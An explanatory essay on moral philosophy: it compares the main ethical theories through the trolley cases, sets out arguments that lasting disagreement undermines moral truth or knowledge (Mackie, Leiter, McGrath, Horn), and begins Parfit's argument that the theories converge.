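# Lasting Disagreement Among Moral Philosophers and the Claim That Moral Theories Converge

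## What it means for moral theories to disagree or converge

A moral theory, or normative theory, is a general account of which acts are right or wrong and why. Philosophers have proposed such theories since antiquity, and those with the most defenders today fall into a few families. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another, and virtue ethicists start from good character. No family has won general acceptance, and PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that in a 2020 poll of 1,785 philosophers, 37% leaned toward virtue ethics, 32% toward deontology and 31% toward consequentialism (some chose more than one). There was more agreement on some specific questions, as 82% of those who answered thought first-trimester abortion permissible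 and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible.

If philosophers work out which acts are wrong by applying a theory, those with rival theories should often reach different answers, so it is odd that they agree as much as they do. Perhaps the theories have more in common than their names suggest. The theories may also influence practical judgments less than their defenders suppose, or the agreement may come from something else, such as shared politics. Choosing among these explanations requires care with the word "agree", because two people can agree about what to do while disagreeing about almost everything else.

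### The theories

Consequentialists hold that rightness depends only on how good outcomes are, but they differ over what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians count only welfare, usually summed over everyone affected, while others add such things as knowledge, fairness or respect for rights. The simplest version is act consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that an act is right if and only if the total good it brings about, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act open to the agent at the time. Rule consequentialists instead hold that an act is wrong if and only if it violates a rule whose acceptance would have better consequences than the acceptance of any incompatible rule. If breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, all effects included, an act consequentialist must favour breaking it,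 but a rule consequentialist can favour keeping it, provided that people do better on the whole with a rule of promise-keeping that makes no exception for small gains.

Immanuel Kant's theory is the best-known form of deontology. One of his formulations of the supreme moral principle requires people to use humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Everyone uses other people as means, as a passenger uses a taxi driver, so what the principle forbids depends on the meaning of "merely". Pauline Kleingeld's *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (2020) proposes that an agent uses someone merely as a means when the agent uses that person to reach some end without making the use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the person's actual consent. Other Kantians ask whether the person could consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia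 of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* says that Kant seems to have thought the prohibition absolute, and raises the question of whether every act that breaches it is wrong.

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. A contractualist tests a principle by comparing each affected person's objections to it with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Scanlon allows only objections from individuals, considered one at a time. A million mild headaches therefore cannot add up to a complaint that outweighs one person's death, whereas a utilitarian who adds up welfare has to accept that they might.

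Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) separates theories that guide choices from theories that assess what kind of person one is and should be. Virtue theories belong to the second group, but they still bear on choices. On a common version, the right act is roughly what an honest, just, brave and kind person would do in the circumstances, given the practical wisdom to see which of those traits matters most there. This is much less of a formula than the other families of theories offer, and many virtue ethicists think ethical guidance should be this way.

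### The switch and the footbridge

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, devised a series of variants, two of which have become standard. In the switch case, the driver is incapacitated, and a bystander can divert the trolley away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him off, which would kill him. In both cases, intervening kills one man and saves five. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, and Thomson asked what difference between the cases could explain this.

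For an act consequentialist, there is no moral difference between the two cases if the further effects are the same. On this view, the bystander should act in both because five deaths are worse than one.

Rule consequentialists can distinguish the cases. Their usual argument concerns a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism explains, doctors who accepted a rule permitting this would often misjudge the consequences, and patients who knew of the rule would stay away from hospitals. The best rule therefore forbids the operation, even when it would do more good than harm. A rule that let bystanders push people off bridges whenever they thought it would save more lives would have similar problems. A rule about diverting runaway vehicles toward fewer people would probably cause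 less fear and fewer mistakes, but this is a prediction about human behavior, and rule consequentialists can be no more confident in their verdict than in that prediction.

On the Kantian view presented in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kantian Deontology* (2014), the bystander at the switch does not use the man who dies. His death is an unintended result of saving the others, and the rescue would have worked just as well had he not been there. Pushing the man off the bridge does use him, because the rescue depends on his body.

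Thomson thought this explanation failed, and built another case to show why. In this case, the side track loops back to rejoin the main one, so the trolley would come round and kill the five if the lone workman's body did not stop it. Saving the five now depends on the trolley hitting him. Diverting the trolley still seemed permissible to Thomson, who found it hard to believe that an extra stretch of track could make a permissible act forbidden. Some Kantians accept that the extra track can make this difference. Kleingeld replies instead that whether an agent uses someone depends on the agent's own reasoning, and that Thomson had looked at the causal role of the victim's body. Kleingeld uses this to explain the difference between the two standard cases, without settling whether diverting the trolley is permissible at all. In 2008 Thomson concluded that it is not permissible for the bystander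 to divert the trolley.

Some other deontologists rely on the doctrine of double effect, an old Catholic principle that forbids intending an evil, even as a means to something good, but sometimes allows an evil that one merely foresees. Others hold that redirecting an existing threat from many people to a few does not count as causing a death in the way that pushing someone does. Both views permit flipping the switch but forbid pushing the person.

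The comparison is awkward for contractualists because each of the five stands to lose exactly what the one does. Scanlon lets numbers break such a tie. If a principle required the bystander to ignore the additional lives, the people who would lose them could reasonably object that their lives were treated as making no difference. This argument supports throwing the switch, but taken alone it would also support pushing the heavy man, so a contractualist who wants to forbid pushing needs an objection that he has and the lone workman lacks. One candidate is that a principle allowing the push would let anyone use another person's body whenever doing so would save more lives. That objection may look stronger or weaker depending on when people raise it. Before people know which position they will occupy, someone equally likely to be any of the six has five chances in six of surviving if the principle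 requires the push, and one in six if it forbids it.

A virtue ethicist would ask what a just and kind person with good judgment would do. A kind person wants to save the five in both cases, but it is hard to picture a just person throwing a stranger off a bridge, and readiness to do so might be a sign of callousness. The answer is less clear at the switch, and two virtue ethicists could disagree there without either having misunderstood the theory.

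### Levels of agreement

The footbridge case therefore divides the families of moral theories less than its fame suggests. Kantians, most other deontologists and many rule consequentialists all say that the bystander should not push the heavy man. They share a verdict, which is a judgment that a particular act or kind of act is right, wrong or permissible, but they explain it differently. The Kantian objects to what the bystander does to the man, while the rule consequentialist objects to what would happen if people generally accepted a rule allowing it.

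People can agree about morality at four levels: verdicts, principles, explanations, and the status of moral claims. Principles are the general rules from which people derive their verdicts. Two people can accept the same principle, such as "don't break your promises", but explain differently why breaking a promise is wrong. The status of moral claims concerns whether any of them are true and, if so, whether their truth depends on what people think or want. Convergence in verdicts means that different theories or reasoners give the same verdicts, whatever their reasons. Convergence in theory also requires the same principles and the same explanation of why acts are right or wrong.

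Act and rule consequentialists show that moral theories can agree on principles but disagree about what explains them. Hardly any act consequentialists recommend calculating the consequences of every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives their reasons: people often lack the information, getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth, they make mistakes or favor themselves when they calculate, and nobody would trust neighbors who might lie or steal whenever they calculated that it would do more good. (Some consequentialists dispute the last point.) So act consequentialists, like rule consequentialists, mostly tell people to follow familiar rules against harming, stealing and lying. They still disagree about what makes an act wrong. If a surgeon follows the rule and lets five patients die when killing one really would have done more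 good, the act consequentialist has to say that the surgeon did the wrong thing, even if following the rule is a sensible habit.

People who disagree over verdicts can also agree on principles. Those who share a principle about preventing murder may still disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) adds the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If conditions in those societies differ enough, the same basic principles could support both judgments. Counting conflicting verdicts may therefore overstate how far apart people are in theory, and counting shared verdicts may understate it.

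### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this, either because they think no moral claim is true or because they think moral truth depends on attitudes, for instance on a society's standards. Philosophers who share a moral theory can disagree about realism. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that the basic principles of ethics were self-evident truths. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century utilitarian, thought that moral judgments were prescriptions, closer to commands than to descriptions of fact. They could agree that welfare is what matters, and agree on many verdicts, while disagreeing about what they were doing when they called an act wrong.

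A person's view of the status of moral claims also affects how they understand moral disagreement. Suppose one person says that eating meat is wrong and another says that it is not. For a realist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement explains, this is like a dispute about the age of the Earth, and at least one of them is mistaken. Philosophers who take moral convictions to be attitudes such as desires or dislikes see a clash between people who cannot both get what they want. On a crude subjectivism, each speaker only reports a personal attitude, so both reports can be true and the dispute seems to vanish. Critics have long counted this against the view.

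### Ideal agreement and truth

All of this concerns what people actually think, but many arguments about convergence are about idealized reasoning, meaning what people would think with full information, no logical errors and unlimited time. Opponents over the death penalty might agree if they knew all its effects, and people who agree today because they grew up with the same customs might disagree if they thought harder. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" when it would persist in ideal circumstances, though by "ideal" they often mean only the best circumstances that human inquirers could hope to reach, in which time is still limited.

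It is hard to say which features of actual reasoning an ideal reasoner would lack. Ignorance and faulty logic are easy to rule out, but emotion is a harder case. Some psychologists attribute the common reluctance to push the man off the bridge to an emotional reaction. Anyone who counts such reactions as distortions will expect ideal reasoners to push more readily. Someone who thinks that emotions can help people notice what matters will describe the ideal reasoner differently and expect a different answer. Philosophers can therefore build the conclusion they meant to test into their definition of ideal reasoning.

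For a moral realist, even ideal reasoners could agree on something false. Nearly every astronomer believed for centuries that the Earth stood still. Similarly, people with perfect logic and full knowledge of the non-moral facts could converge on a moral error if they all started from the same mistaken value, because they would only be working out its consequences. A moral claim could also be true, on the realist view, even if ideal reasoners never came to agree on it. Some anti-realists instead take moral truth to consist in what suitably idealized people would accept, so if all such people converged, they could not be wrong.

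### The positions in dispute

Some philosophers argue that such persistent disagreement is evidence against moral truth, or at least against moral knowledge. Derek Parfit argued that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists will arrive at a single view, which he called the Triple Theory, once they improve their theories. Some utilitarians hold that anyone who reasons impartially will become a utilitarian. Others think that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and that this is enough for many purposes. Optimists about convergence attribute present disagreement to ignorance, bias, self-interest and the short history of secular ethics, and expect it to shrink as these obstacles diminish. Critics reply that theories that agree about familiar cases disagree about extreme ones. The most pessimistic hold that even ideal reasoners would reach different conclusions if they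 started with different values.

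## The argument that lasting disagreement counts against moral truth or moral knowledge

Disagreement about a question does not by itself show that the question has no answer. Doctors long disagreed about what causes stomach ulcers, though ulcers had a cause all along. Drawing a conclusion about morality from moral disagreement therefore requires further premises. Some philosophers argue that there are no moral truths, because this best explains the disagreement. Others leave open whether there are moral truths, but argue that people who know how many capable thinkers disagree with them cannot claim to know that they are right.

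### Mackie's argument from relativity

The argument against moral truth is ancient. The Greek skeptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The best-known modern version comes from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no objective values. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, we can set out Mackie's "argument from relativity" like this:

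1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, periods and social groups.
2. Differences in how people live explain this variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values and most people perceive them badly.
3. The variation is therefore a reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they disagree because they speculate on inadequate evidence. He thought moral beliefs come instead from how people live. For example, he held that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

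Realists can reply that some of the variation is superficial because people are applying the same basic principles in different conditions. Differing views of polygamy may be an example. Mackie acknowledged this possibility but played down its importance.

A bigger problem is that Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral realism. Even if people approve of monogamy because they practice it, monogamy could still be objectively right or wrong. Realists also point out that moral views sometimes converge, as they have on slavery, and suggest that people are discovering moral truths. If Mackie's appeal to how people live could explain this agreement as well as the disagreement, realists would lose some of their evidence.

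Mackie needs a premise about what we should expect to see if moral facts exist before he can treat the disagreement as direct evidence against realism. David Enoch, who defends realism, is among several who have made this point. Moral facts that nobody could discover would be compatible with any amount of disagreement. The missing premise might be David Wiggins's suggestion that truths command agreement under favorable circumstances. Realists could reject it and say that moral facts are beyond our reach, but few want to, since a morality that nobody can know about is of little use. They usually say instead that circumstances have not been favorable, because most people who argue about morality are missing relevant facts, have something to gain from one answer, or have not thought about the question for long.

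### Leiter's argument about philosophers

These excuses are less convincing for moral philosophers. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) consists of an essay by Brian Leiter, an American philosopher and Nietzsche scholar, and replies from other philosophers. Leiter sets aside disputes between cultures and among the public. What he calls the "most important and embarrassing fact" about the history of moral theory is that philosophers have not agreed on any of its foundations. His argument, which he draws from Nietzsche, has roughly these steps:

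1. For more than two thousand years, moral philosophers have failed to agree on foundational questions, such as whether an act's consequences are what make it right.
2. They are rational and well informed, and have worked in conditions about as good as human inquirers get.
3. The best explanation is that there are no facts about these questions, which leaves philosophers free to adopt whichever theories suit their psychological needs.
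4. So there are probably no such facts.

Nietzsche thought that moral philosophers start from a "desire of the heart" and look for reasons afterwards. Because people's needs differ, someone will always find the premises of a given theory acceptable. Leiter adds that lifelong Kantians do not become utilitarians, or vice versa. He sees progress within each tradition (most utilitarians think John Stuart Mill improved on Jeremy Bentham) but none across traditions. He also doubts that self-interest explains the disagreement, since many of the great moral philosophers were rich or did not care about money.

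In one reply, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood denies that the disagreement is as deep as Leiter thinks. Moral philosophers all agree that it is normally wrong to break promises, tell lies or torture people, yet Leiter concludes that there are no objective moral truths. Disagreement about what ultimately makes promise-breaking wrong is weak evidence that it isn't wrong.

Wedgwood also doubts that philosophers believe their own theories very strongly. Suppose a philosopher gives one theory a 40% chance of being true and two rivals 30% each. She may spend a career defending her favorite while thinking it more likely false than true, and a colleague who defends one of the rivals may differ from her by only ten percentage points. If the margins were usually this small, though, one would expect philosophers to change sides fairly often, and Leiter's claim is that they hardly ever do. (He gives no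 figures.)

Even deep and lasting disagreement might only show that a question is hard. Wedgwood's example is the English Reformation. Historians have argued for at least fifty years about whether rulers imposed it on an unwilling population or it began as a popular movement, and no one infers that there is no fact of the matter. Nietzsche's own atheism is also awkward for the argument. He was sure that there is no god, although intelligent people had argued about it for millennia and many of them badly wanted to believe. According to another reply, psychological needs can explain why people hold conflicting views on a subject that has objective answers.

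Leiter also thinks that we never need moral facts to explain anything we observe. If he is right, that already counts against moral facts, and it is unclear how much the disagreement among philosophers adds.

Julian Young, who also replied to Leiter, thinks the theorists share the mistake of wanting principles without exceptions, like Newton's laws. In his view, moral truths hold only for the most part. He imagines a captain who has a sick man thrown out of a lifeboat so that the other nineteen can row to safety. We have some inclination to allow this and some to forbid it. Utilitarians build a universal principle on the first inclination and Kantians on the second, but Young thinks such rare cases have no right answer. He still holds that it is simply true that parents should care for their children. Other philosophers attribute the disagreement among theorists to bias, temperament or the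 short history of secular ethics. Any of these explanations would weaken Leiter's case if it accounted for the disagreement as well as his own does.

### McGrath's argument about knowledge

Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought about disagreement in a more personal way. Suppose my judgment conflicts with someone else's, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in the other person's mind than in my own. Then, Sidgwick held, comparing the two judgments should leave me neutral, at least for a time. In 2008 the American philosopher Sarah McGrath used this principle in an argument about moral knowledge:

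1. On controversial moral questions, other people deny what we believe, and we have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that we are.
2. A belief in that position is not knowledge.
3. So our controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge.

McGrath uses "controversial beliefs" to mean beliefs about issues such as abortion, the death penalty, eating meat and how much we must give to people in dire need. She does not argue against the existence of moral truths, and some of these beliefs may well be true.

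She supports the second premise with an everyday case, which Rach Cosker-Rowland (2019) quotes in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*. You think your train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice looked at an old timetable, you can ignore her. If you have no such reason to think the mistake is hers, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you happen to be right. Cosker-Rowland adds that your reason for doubting Alice has to be independent of the disagreement. Otherwise you could always say that you remember seeing "quarter past" on the timetable, so Alice must be wrong.

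This is a form of conciliationism, the view that learning that an epistemic peer disagrees with you should make you less confident in your belief. A peer is, roughly, someone you have no independent reason to think is less likely than you to be right. Philosophers who hold the opposing "steadfast" view think you can often keep your belief, for instance because you in fact assessed the evidence correctly.

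McGrath's first premise is harder to defend, because most of us think that some people have better moral judgment than others. She does not deny this, but argues that we cannot tell who they are. We can identify good weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but we have no agreed set of moral facts against which to test a priest or a moral philosopher. Moral philosophers also do not agree among themselves in a way that might mark them as experts. McGrath does not extend this doubt to evolution, which many people also reject, because we can identify the experts on evolution and they agree.

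Nathan King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argued that this premise lacks support and is probably false. One of his examples was the abolitionists, and according to Ben Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath conceded that they had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgment. We know from other subjects that financial interests distort people's views, so the abolitionists could distrust slavery's defenders without assuming that slavery was wrong. McGrath then asked whether, in any present controversy, one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman suggests same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women as examples. Whatever one thinks of those examples, McGrath's concession means that we have to check her premise separately for each controversy.

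Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's standard would also deprive us of scientific knowledge. Some pastors hold that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils. They dispute both the evidence and biologists' status as experts, so there seems to be no uncontroversial way to check who is right. Cosker-Rowland replies that, other things being equal, we should prefer the theory that requires fewer kinds of things to exist, and an ancient Earth does not require a supernatural being who plants fossils. Young-earth believers seem to accept this principle themselves. Nothing similar appears to settle the dispute about abortion, so Cosker-Rowland thinks McGrath's moral skepticism survives.

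### Who counts as a peer, and how many there are

A single dissenter is not always a reason for doubt. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, imagines a large group of friends, all equally good at mental arithmetic, splitting a restaurant bill. If you and nearly everyone else calculate that each person owes $35 and one friend gets $40, that friend has probably made the mistake. Cosker-Rowland therefore thinks we must suspend judgment only when our peers are substantially divided. This means a split between 40/60 and 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, or no clear majority for any theory when the question is which of several is best. Katia Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, similarly thinks that if 70 of your peers agree with you and 30 do not, you may have to become less confident but need not become agnostic.

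If only philosophers count as peers, this argument threatens moral theories more than it threatens many verdicts on particular questions. In the 2020 poll, none of the three main families of theories came close to a majority, while large majorities agreed about first-trimester abortion and capital punishment. But McGrath sees no grounds for trusting philosophers more than other people, and Cosker-Rowland cites surveys in which the American public splits close to 50/50 on the morality of both abortion and the death penalty. If the public also counts as peers, the argument threatens philosophers' verdicts on these two questions as well.

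Counting everyone equally has stranger results. Sherman tentatively thinks that there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning. Since a large majority of Americans disagree, Sherman would have to not only give up this opinion but become highly confident that cloning is wrong. The dead may have to count as well. The philosopher David Killoren has suggested that most of our peers throughout history probably found slavery permissible. Sherman replies that it is unclear which view more people have held, because the world's population has grown enormously since the 19th century, while disapproval of slavery was spreading. The views that survive from earlier times are also likely to be those of the powerful, who gained most from slavery.

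Vavova's way of deciding who counts as a peer avoids some of these results. To judge whether someone who disagrees with you is equally likely to be right, you have to set aside the disputed belief and your reasons for it, and rely on the evidence that remains. Suppose you disagree with three people about abortion. You agree with Ann about every other moral question, disagree with Beth about many of them, and disagree with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, about all of them. You have a lot of evidence that Ann usually gets moral questions right, so her disagreement should trouble you. Once you set aside everything you and Clarisse dispute, you have no evidence left that could show she is a peer.

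Kieran Setiya objects to conciliationism by imagining a clever, well-informed stranger with monstrous moral beliefs. He thinks conciliationists would have to take the stranger's views seriously, when the right response is to condemn them. Vavova replies that we have to revise our beliefs only when we have good reason to think the other person is equally reliable. King suggests a stricter rule, on which we may keep a belief only if we have good reason to think ourselves more reliable than the dissenter. Vavova rejects this rule because it leads to skepticism about everything. If someone disagreed with us on every subject, moral or not, we would have no neutral grounds for thinking ourselves more reliable, and would have to give up all our beliefs.

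On Vavova's account, we can therefore go on believing that pain is bad and that parents should care for their children. We may have to be agnostic about torture, the death penalty and the correct theory of right action. Vavova finds this reasonable because our evidence on these questions may be poor and we are prone to bias about some of them. The account also implies that philosophers with rival theories are more like Ann than Clarisse. A Kantian and a utilitarian who agree on most everyday verdicts have plenty of evidence of each other's good judgment, so they have more reason than most people to let their disagreement lower their confidence.

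### Beliefs we could easily have lacked

McGrath's argument does not cast doubt on moral beliefs that almost everyone shares. Some philosophers try to challenge those too, by treating disagreement over other moral questions as evidence that something is wrong with how we form moral beliefs in general.

One possible underlying fault is that our moral beliefs depend too much on luck. If you read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, your belief is true, but you could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong. Philosophers call a belief "safe" if the person could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method, and some think that only safe beliefs can be knowledge. Suppose that eating meat is wrong and that Jane believes it is. Other people with a similar upbringing and education have thought about it in the same way and decided that it is fine. Jane could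 easily have reached their conclusion, so her belief is true but unsafe.

It is difficult to say when two people have used the same method, because the answer depends on how specifically we describe what they did. Jane and her opponents used the same method if we say only that they all "thought about it carefully". But if Jane asked what animals could reasonably object to and her opponents asked what their parents would say, then they used different methods, and her opponents' mistake is little evidence of how easily Jane could have made one.

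The philosopher Justin Horn avoids some of this difficulty by naming the method most moral philosophers use, "reflective equilibrium". They start with intuitive judgments about cases and principles, then adjust them until they fit together and fit the non-moral facts. Eric Sampson explains in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that Horn worries people with different starting intuitions can follow this method perfectly and still reach different conclusions. For example, some environmentalists think that rivers and mountains have value apart from their use to creatures that can feel. Others disagree, and neither side seems to have missed a fact or made an error in logic. If there is enough disagreement like this, the method leads many people to false beliefs, and none of us has a special reason to think it works better for us. We would then lose our justification for every moral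 belief we formed this way, controversial or not. Horn does not claim to know how much of this disagreement there is.

### Whether the arguments defeat themselves

Philosophers also disagree about arguments from disagreement. Sampson argues that all the main versions undermine themselves because they rely on controversial claims about knowledge or about what exists. If controversy is a reason to doubt moral claims, it is also a reason to doubt the claims these arguments rely on.

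Conciliationists are the clearest target. Many capable philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard conciliationists should suspend judgment about it, and nobody should give up a moral belief because of a principle that nobody can rationally believe. Conciliationists have given several answers:

- David Christensen accepts that conciliationists should not be confident of their view at present. It could still be true, and if philosophers came to agree on it, they could rationally believe it.
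- Adam Elga makes an exception for conciliationism itself. A rule for forming beliefs that could tell people to stop following it would be incoherent, he argues, so any correct rule must exempt itself. Christensen objects that this requires people to be certain of their own reasoning about disagreement, when the attraction of conciliationism was that it admits we make mistakes.
- Tomas Bogardus thinks that, on reflection, conciliationism is obviously true, so those who deny it are not peers on this question. Sampson replies that whether it is obvious is even more controversial than whether it is true.

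Sampson is right that conciliationists who want to be confident have no uncontroversial way to justify their confidence. But suspending judgment about conciliationism is different from rejecting it. Someone who thinks it has an even chance of being true also thinks there is an even chance that they are overconfident about abortion, and should presumably become somewhat less sure of their view. The self-defeat objection is therefore stronger against the claim that we must be agnostic about controversial moral questions than against the claim that we should be more modest about them.

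A similar objection to Leiter is that if an absence of facts best explains lasting disagreement among experts, there should be no facts about most of metaphysics and epistemology (the study of knowledge) either. Leiter thinks Nietzsche could accept this, because Nietzsche believed that philosophers build their metaphysics to serve their moral aims. Sampson replies that Leiter's premise about what best explains disagreement belongs to one of those fields, so Leiter would have to say that there is no fact about whether it is true. Enoch has raised the related worry that people who conclude that there are no moral facts are taking a position on the status of morality, where disagreement is just as stubborn as it is within morality.

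Leiter considers whether philosophers' disagreement about his argument undermines it. He says that this dispute is too recent to count as intractable, since it only became explicit in a 1998 paper by Don Loeb. If it lasted, he would look for another explanation, such as moral philosophers' professional interest in believing that their subject is about something. This explanation creates a problem for his argument, because if interests can keep people from agreeing about a question that has an answer, realists can say the same about the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians.

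Defenders of these arguments have a better reply if they can show that moral disagreement differs from philosophical disagreement. Perhaps philosophers who argue about whether a belief is "justified" often mean different things by the word, as William Alston suggested, while people who argue about whether abortion is wrong really disagree. This may be true, but defenders have to establish it separately for each field, which makes the argument much less simple than it first appeared.

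### Theories, verdicts and moral facts

If Leiter is right about the foundations of ethics, no theory of what makes acts wrong is true. Concluding that torture is not wrong requires a further step, which is plausible if verdicts are true only because some general theory is, as many Kantians and utilitarians suppose. Young would reject that step, since he thinks that ordinary moral truths do not depend on exceptionless principles. Some realists also insist that some moral questions have right answers but allow that others do not, because the concepts are vague or the values involved cannot be compared. They then have to explain why competent philosophers fail to notice that these questions have no right answer and keep taking sides on them.

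McGrath's conclusion applies to disputed verdicts. The same reasoning applies to disputed theories, but it does not imply that the verdicts or theories are not true, and people could regain their knowledge if the disagreement ended. Horn's argument would apply to every moral belief we have. Doubts about knowledge that are this broad also count against moral truth, because if nobody has good grounds for believing any particular moral claim, there is less reason to think that any moral claims are true.

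Realists who reject these arguments still face a practical problem. One reply to Leiter points out that if the methods of moral philosophy do not lead people to agree, they do not lead people to agree on the truth, even if there is one. This would be a reason to doubt that constructing moral theories is worthwhile. But this reason holds only if the theories remain rivals however well philosophers develop them, and Derek Parfit argued that they do not.

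## Parfit's argument that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists agree

The British philosopher Derek Parfit believed that some things, including morality, matter whether or not anyone cares about them, and he thought that deep disagreement threatened this belief. Suikkanen (2009), in the introduction to a collection on Parfit's work, describes two projects that grew out of this belief. One was to show that claims about what matters do more than express approval or report desires. The other was to show that the best versions of the main moral theories reach the same conclusions, so that disagreement among rational people would no longer be a reason to doubt that anything really matters.

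Parfit spends much of the first two volumes of *On What Matters* (2011) arguing that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists agree. The volumes also contain commentaries by Susan Wolf, Allen Wood, Barbara Herman and T. M. Scanlon. Parfit gave an early version of the argument in his Berkeley lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002). Later drafts circulated under the title *Climbing the Mountain*, after John Stuart Mill's image of rival theorists who may find that they have been climbing one mountain from opposite sides. Parfit first revises Kant's theory, then derives rule consequentialism from the revised version, and finally brings in Scanlon's contractualism.

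### Revising Kant's formula

Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they could will to be universal laws. A maxim is roughly the policy behind an act. Suppose my maxim is to make lying promises whenever I gain by it. If everyone had this maxim and everyone knew it, nobody would believe a promise, so nobody would gain by making one.

McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, repeat another of Parfit's problem cases, the maxim "give more to charity than the average". Not everyone can give more than the average, so the maxim fails Kant's test, yet there is nothing wrong with acting on it. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, also describes an egoist whose maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. He keeps his promises to protect his reputation, and saves a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. His maxim is bad, but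 these acts are not wrong. Parfit's first revision is therefore to stop testing the policies behind acts.

The second revision replaces "what I could will" with "what everyone could will." A man might be able to will that everyone accept a principle giving women smaller shares of something, but women could not. Kant seems to have assumed that everyone could rationally will whatever one person could, in which case the change would make no difference. With both revisions, the formula becomes what Parfit calls Kantian contractualism: "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will."

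To apply Parfit's formula, each person imagines having the power to choose which principles everyone will accept. There is no bargaining, so the rich and strong have no advantage. People also know who they are, unlike the choosers in John Rawls's theory, who select principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own circumstances. Parfit thought that the veil secures impartiality "crudely, like frontal lobotomy", because it suppresses conflicts between people without resolving them.

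What people could rationally choose depends on their reasons. In one of Parfit's cases, you and a stranger called Black lie in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You have sufficient reason to choose either. Keeping your leg would be much better for you, but Black's life matters as much as yours, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black, who is young and has a good life ahead, could not rationally choose to die to save your leg. Saving Black is therefore the only act that both of you could rationally consent to.

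This way of thinking assumes that other people's well-being gives you reasons whatever you want. Many philosophers and economists think instead that reasons depend on desires. Parfit objects that a fully informed and consistent person could have no desire to avoid future agony, and that on their view this person might have no reason to avoid it. Michael Smith replies, in the collection that Suikkanen introduces, that some desire-based views may have the same practical implications as Parfit's, because even formal requirements of consistency might commit people to caring about particular things. Parfit accepts that if people had reasons only to satisfy their desires or serve their own interests, there would be no set of principles that everyone could rationally choose. His case for agreement in ethics therefore depends on a theory of reasons that philosophers have long disputed.

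The formula also works only if, in most cases, exactly one relevant principle passes the test. Parfit illustrates this with goods that no one owns or has a special claim to, and that would do the same total good however people divided them. Everyone could rationally choose equal shares, but no one could rationally choose a principle that gave them less than an equal share. A woman might generously give up part of her own share, but she would have no reason to want a principle that also reduced the shares of all other women. Since only equal division gives no one less than an equal share, it is the only principle that everyone could rationally choose. Act utilitarians, by contrast, would not object to giving some people nothing, since the total good would be the same.

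### From Kant to rule consequentialism

The main derivation has the same structure on a much larger scale:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for all to accept.
2. People could rationally choose whatever they know they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some principles are "optimific", meaning that things would go best if everyone accepted them.
4. Everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to choose the optimific principles.
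5. No one has conflicting reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
6. So everyone could rationally choose the optimific principles.
7. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
8. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles, which is what rule consequentialists believe.

Step 4 follows almost directly from Parfit's definitions. By the "best" outcome he means the one that everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. This outcome need not have the greatest total welfare, because people may have impartial reasons to want benefits to go to the worse off. Parfit's rule consequentialists therefore need not be utilitarians.

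Step 5 is more contentious. Whatever principles everyone accepts, some people will do much worse than they would have done under others. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue who would die young, along with those she loves, if everyone accepted the optimific principles. He believes that we have sufficient reason to give up our lives to save two strangers, so he thinks that Blue could choose these principles. But he tries not to rely on that belief. Blue is choosing what everyone will accept, now and in the future, and he assumes that several million other people would die if she chose badly. Even if she needs to give a stranger's well-being only one-millionth of the weight that she gives her own, she would then have sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles. Perhaps she could also rationally refuse, but Parfit needs to show only that choosing them would not be irrational.

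Parfit's argument for step 7 is that any significantly different principles would make things go worse overall and would also be much worse for some people. These people would have both impartial and personal reasons to reject such principles, so they could not rationally choose them.

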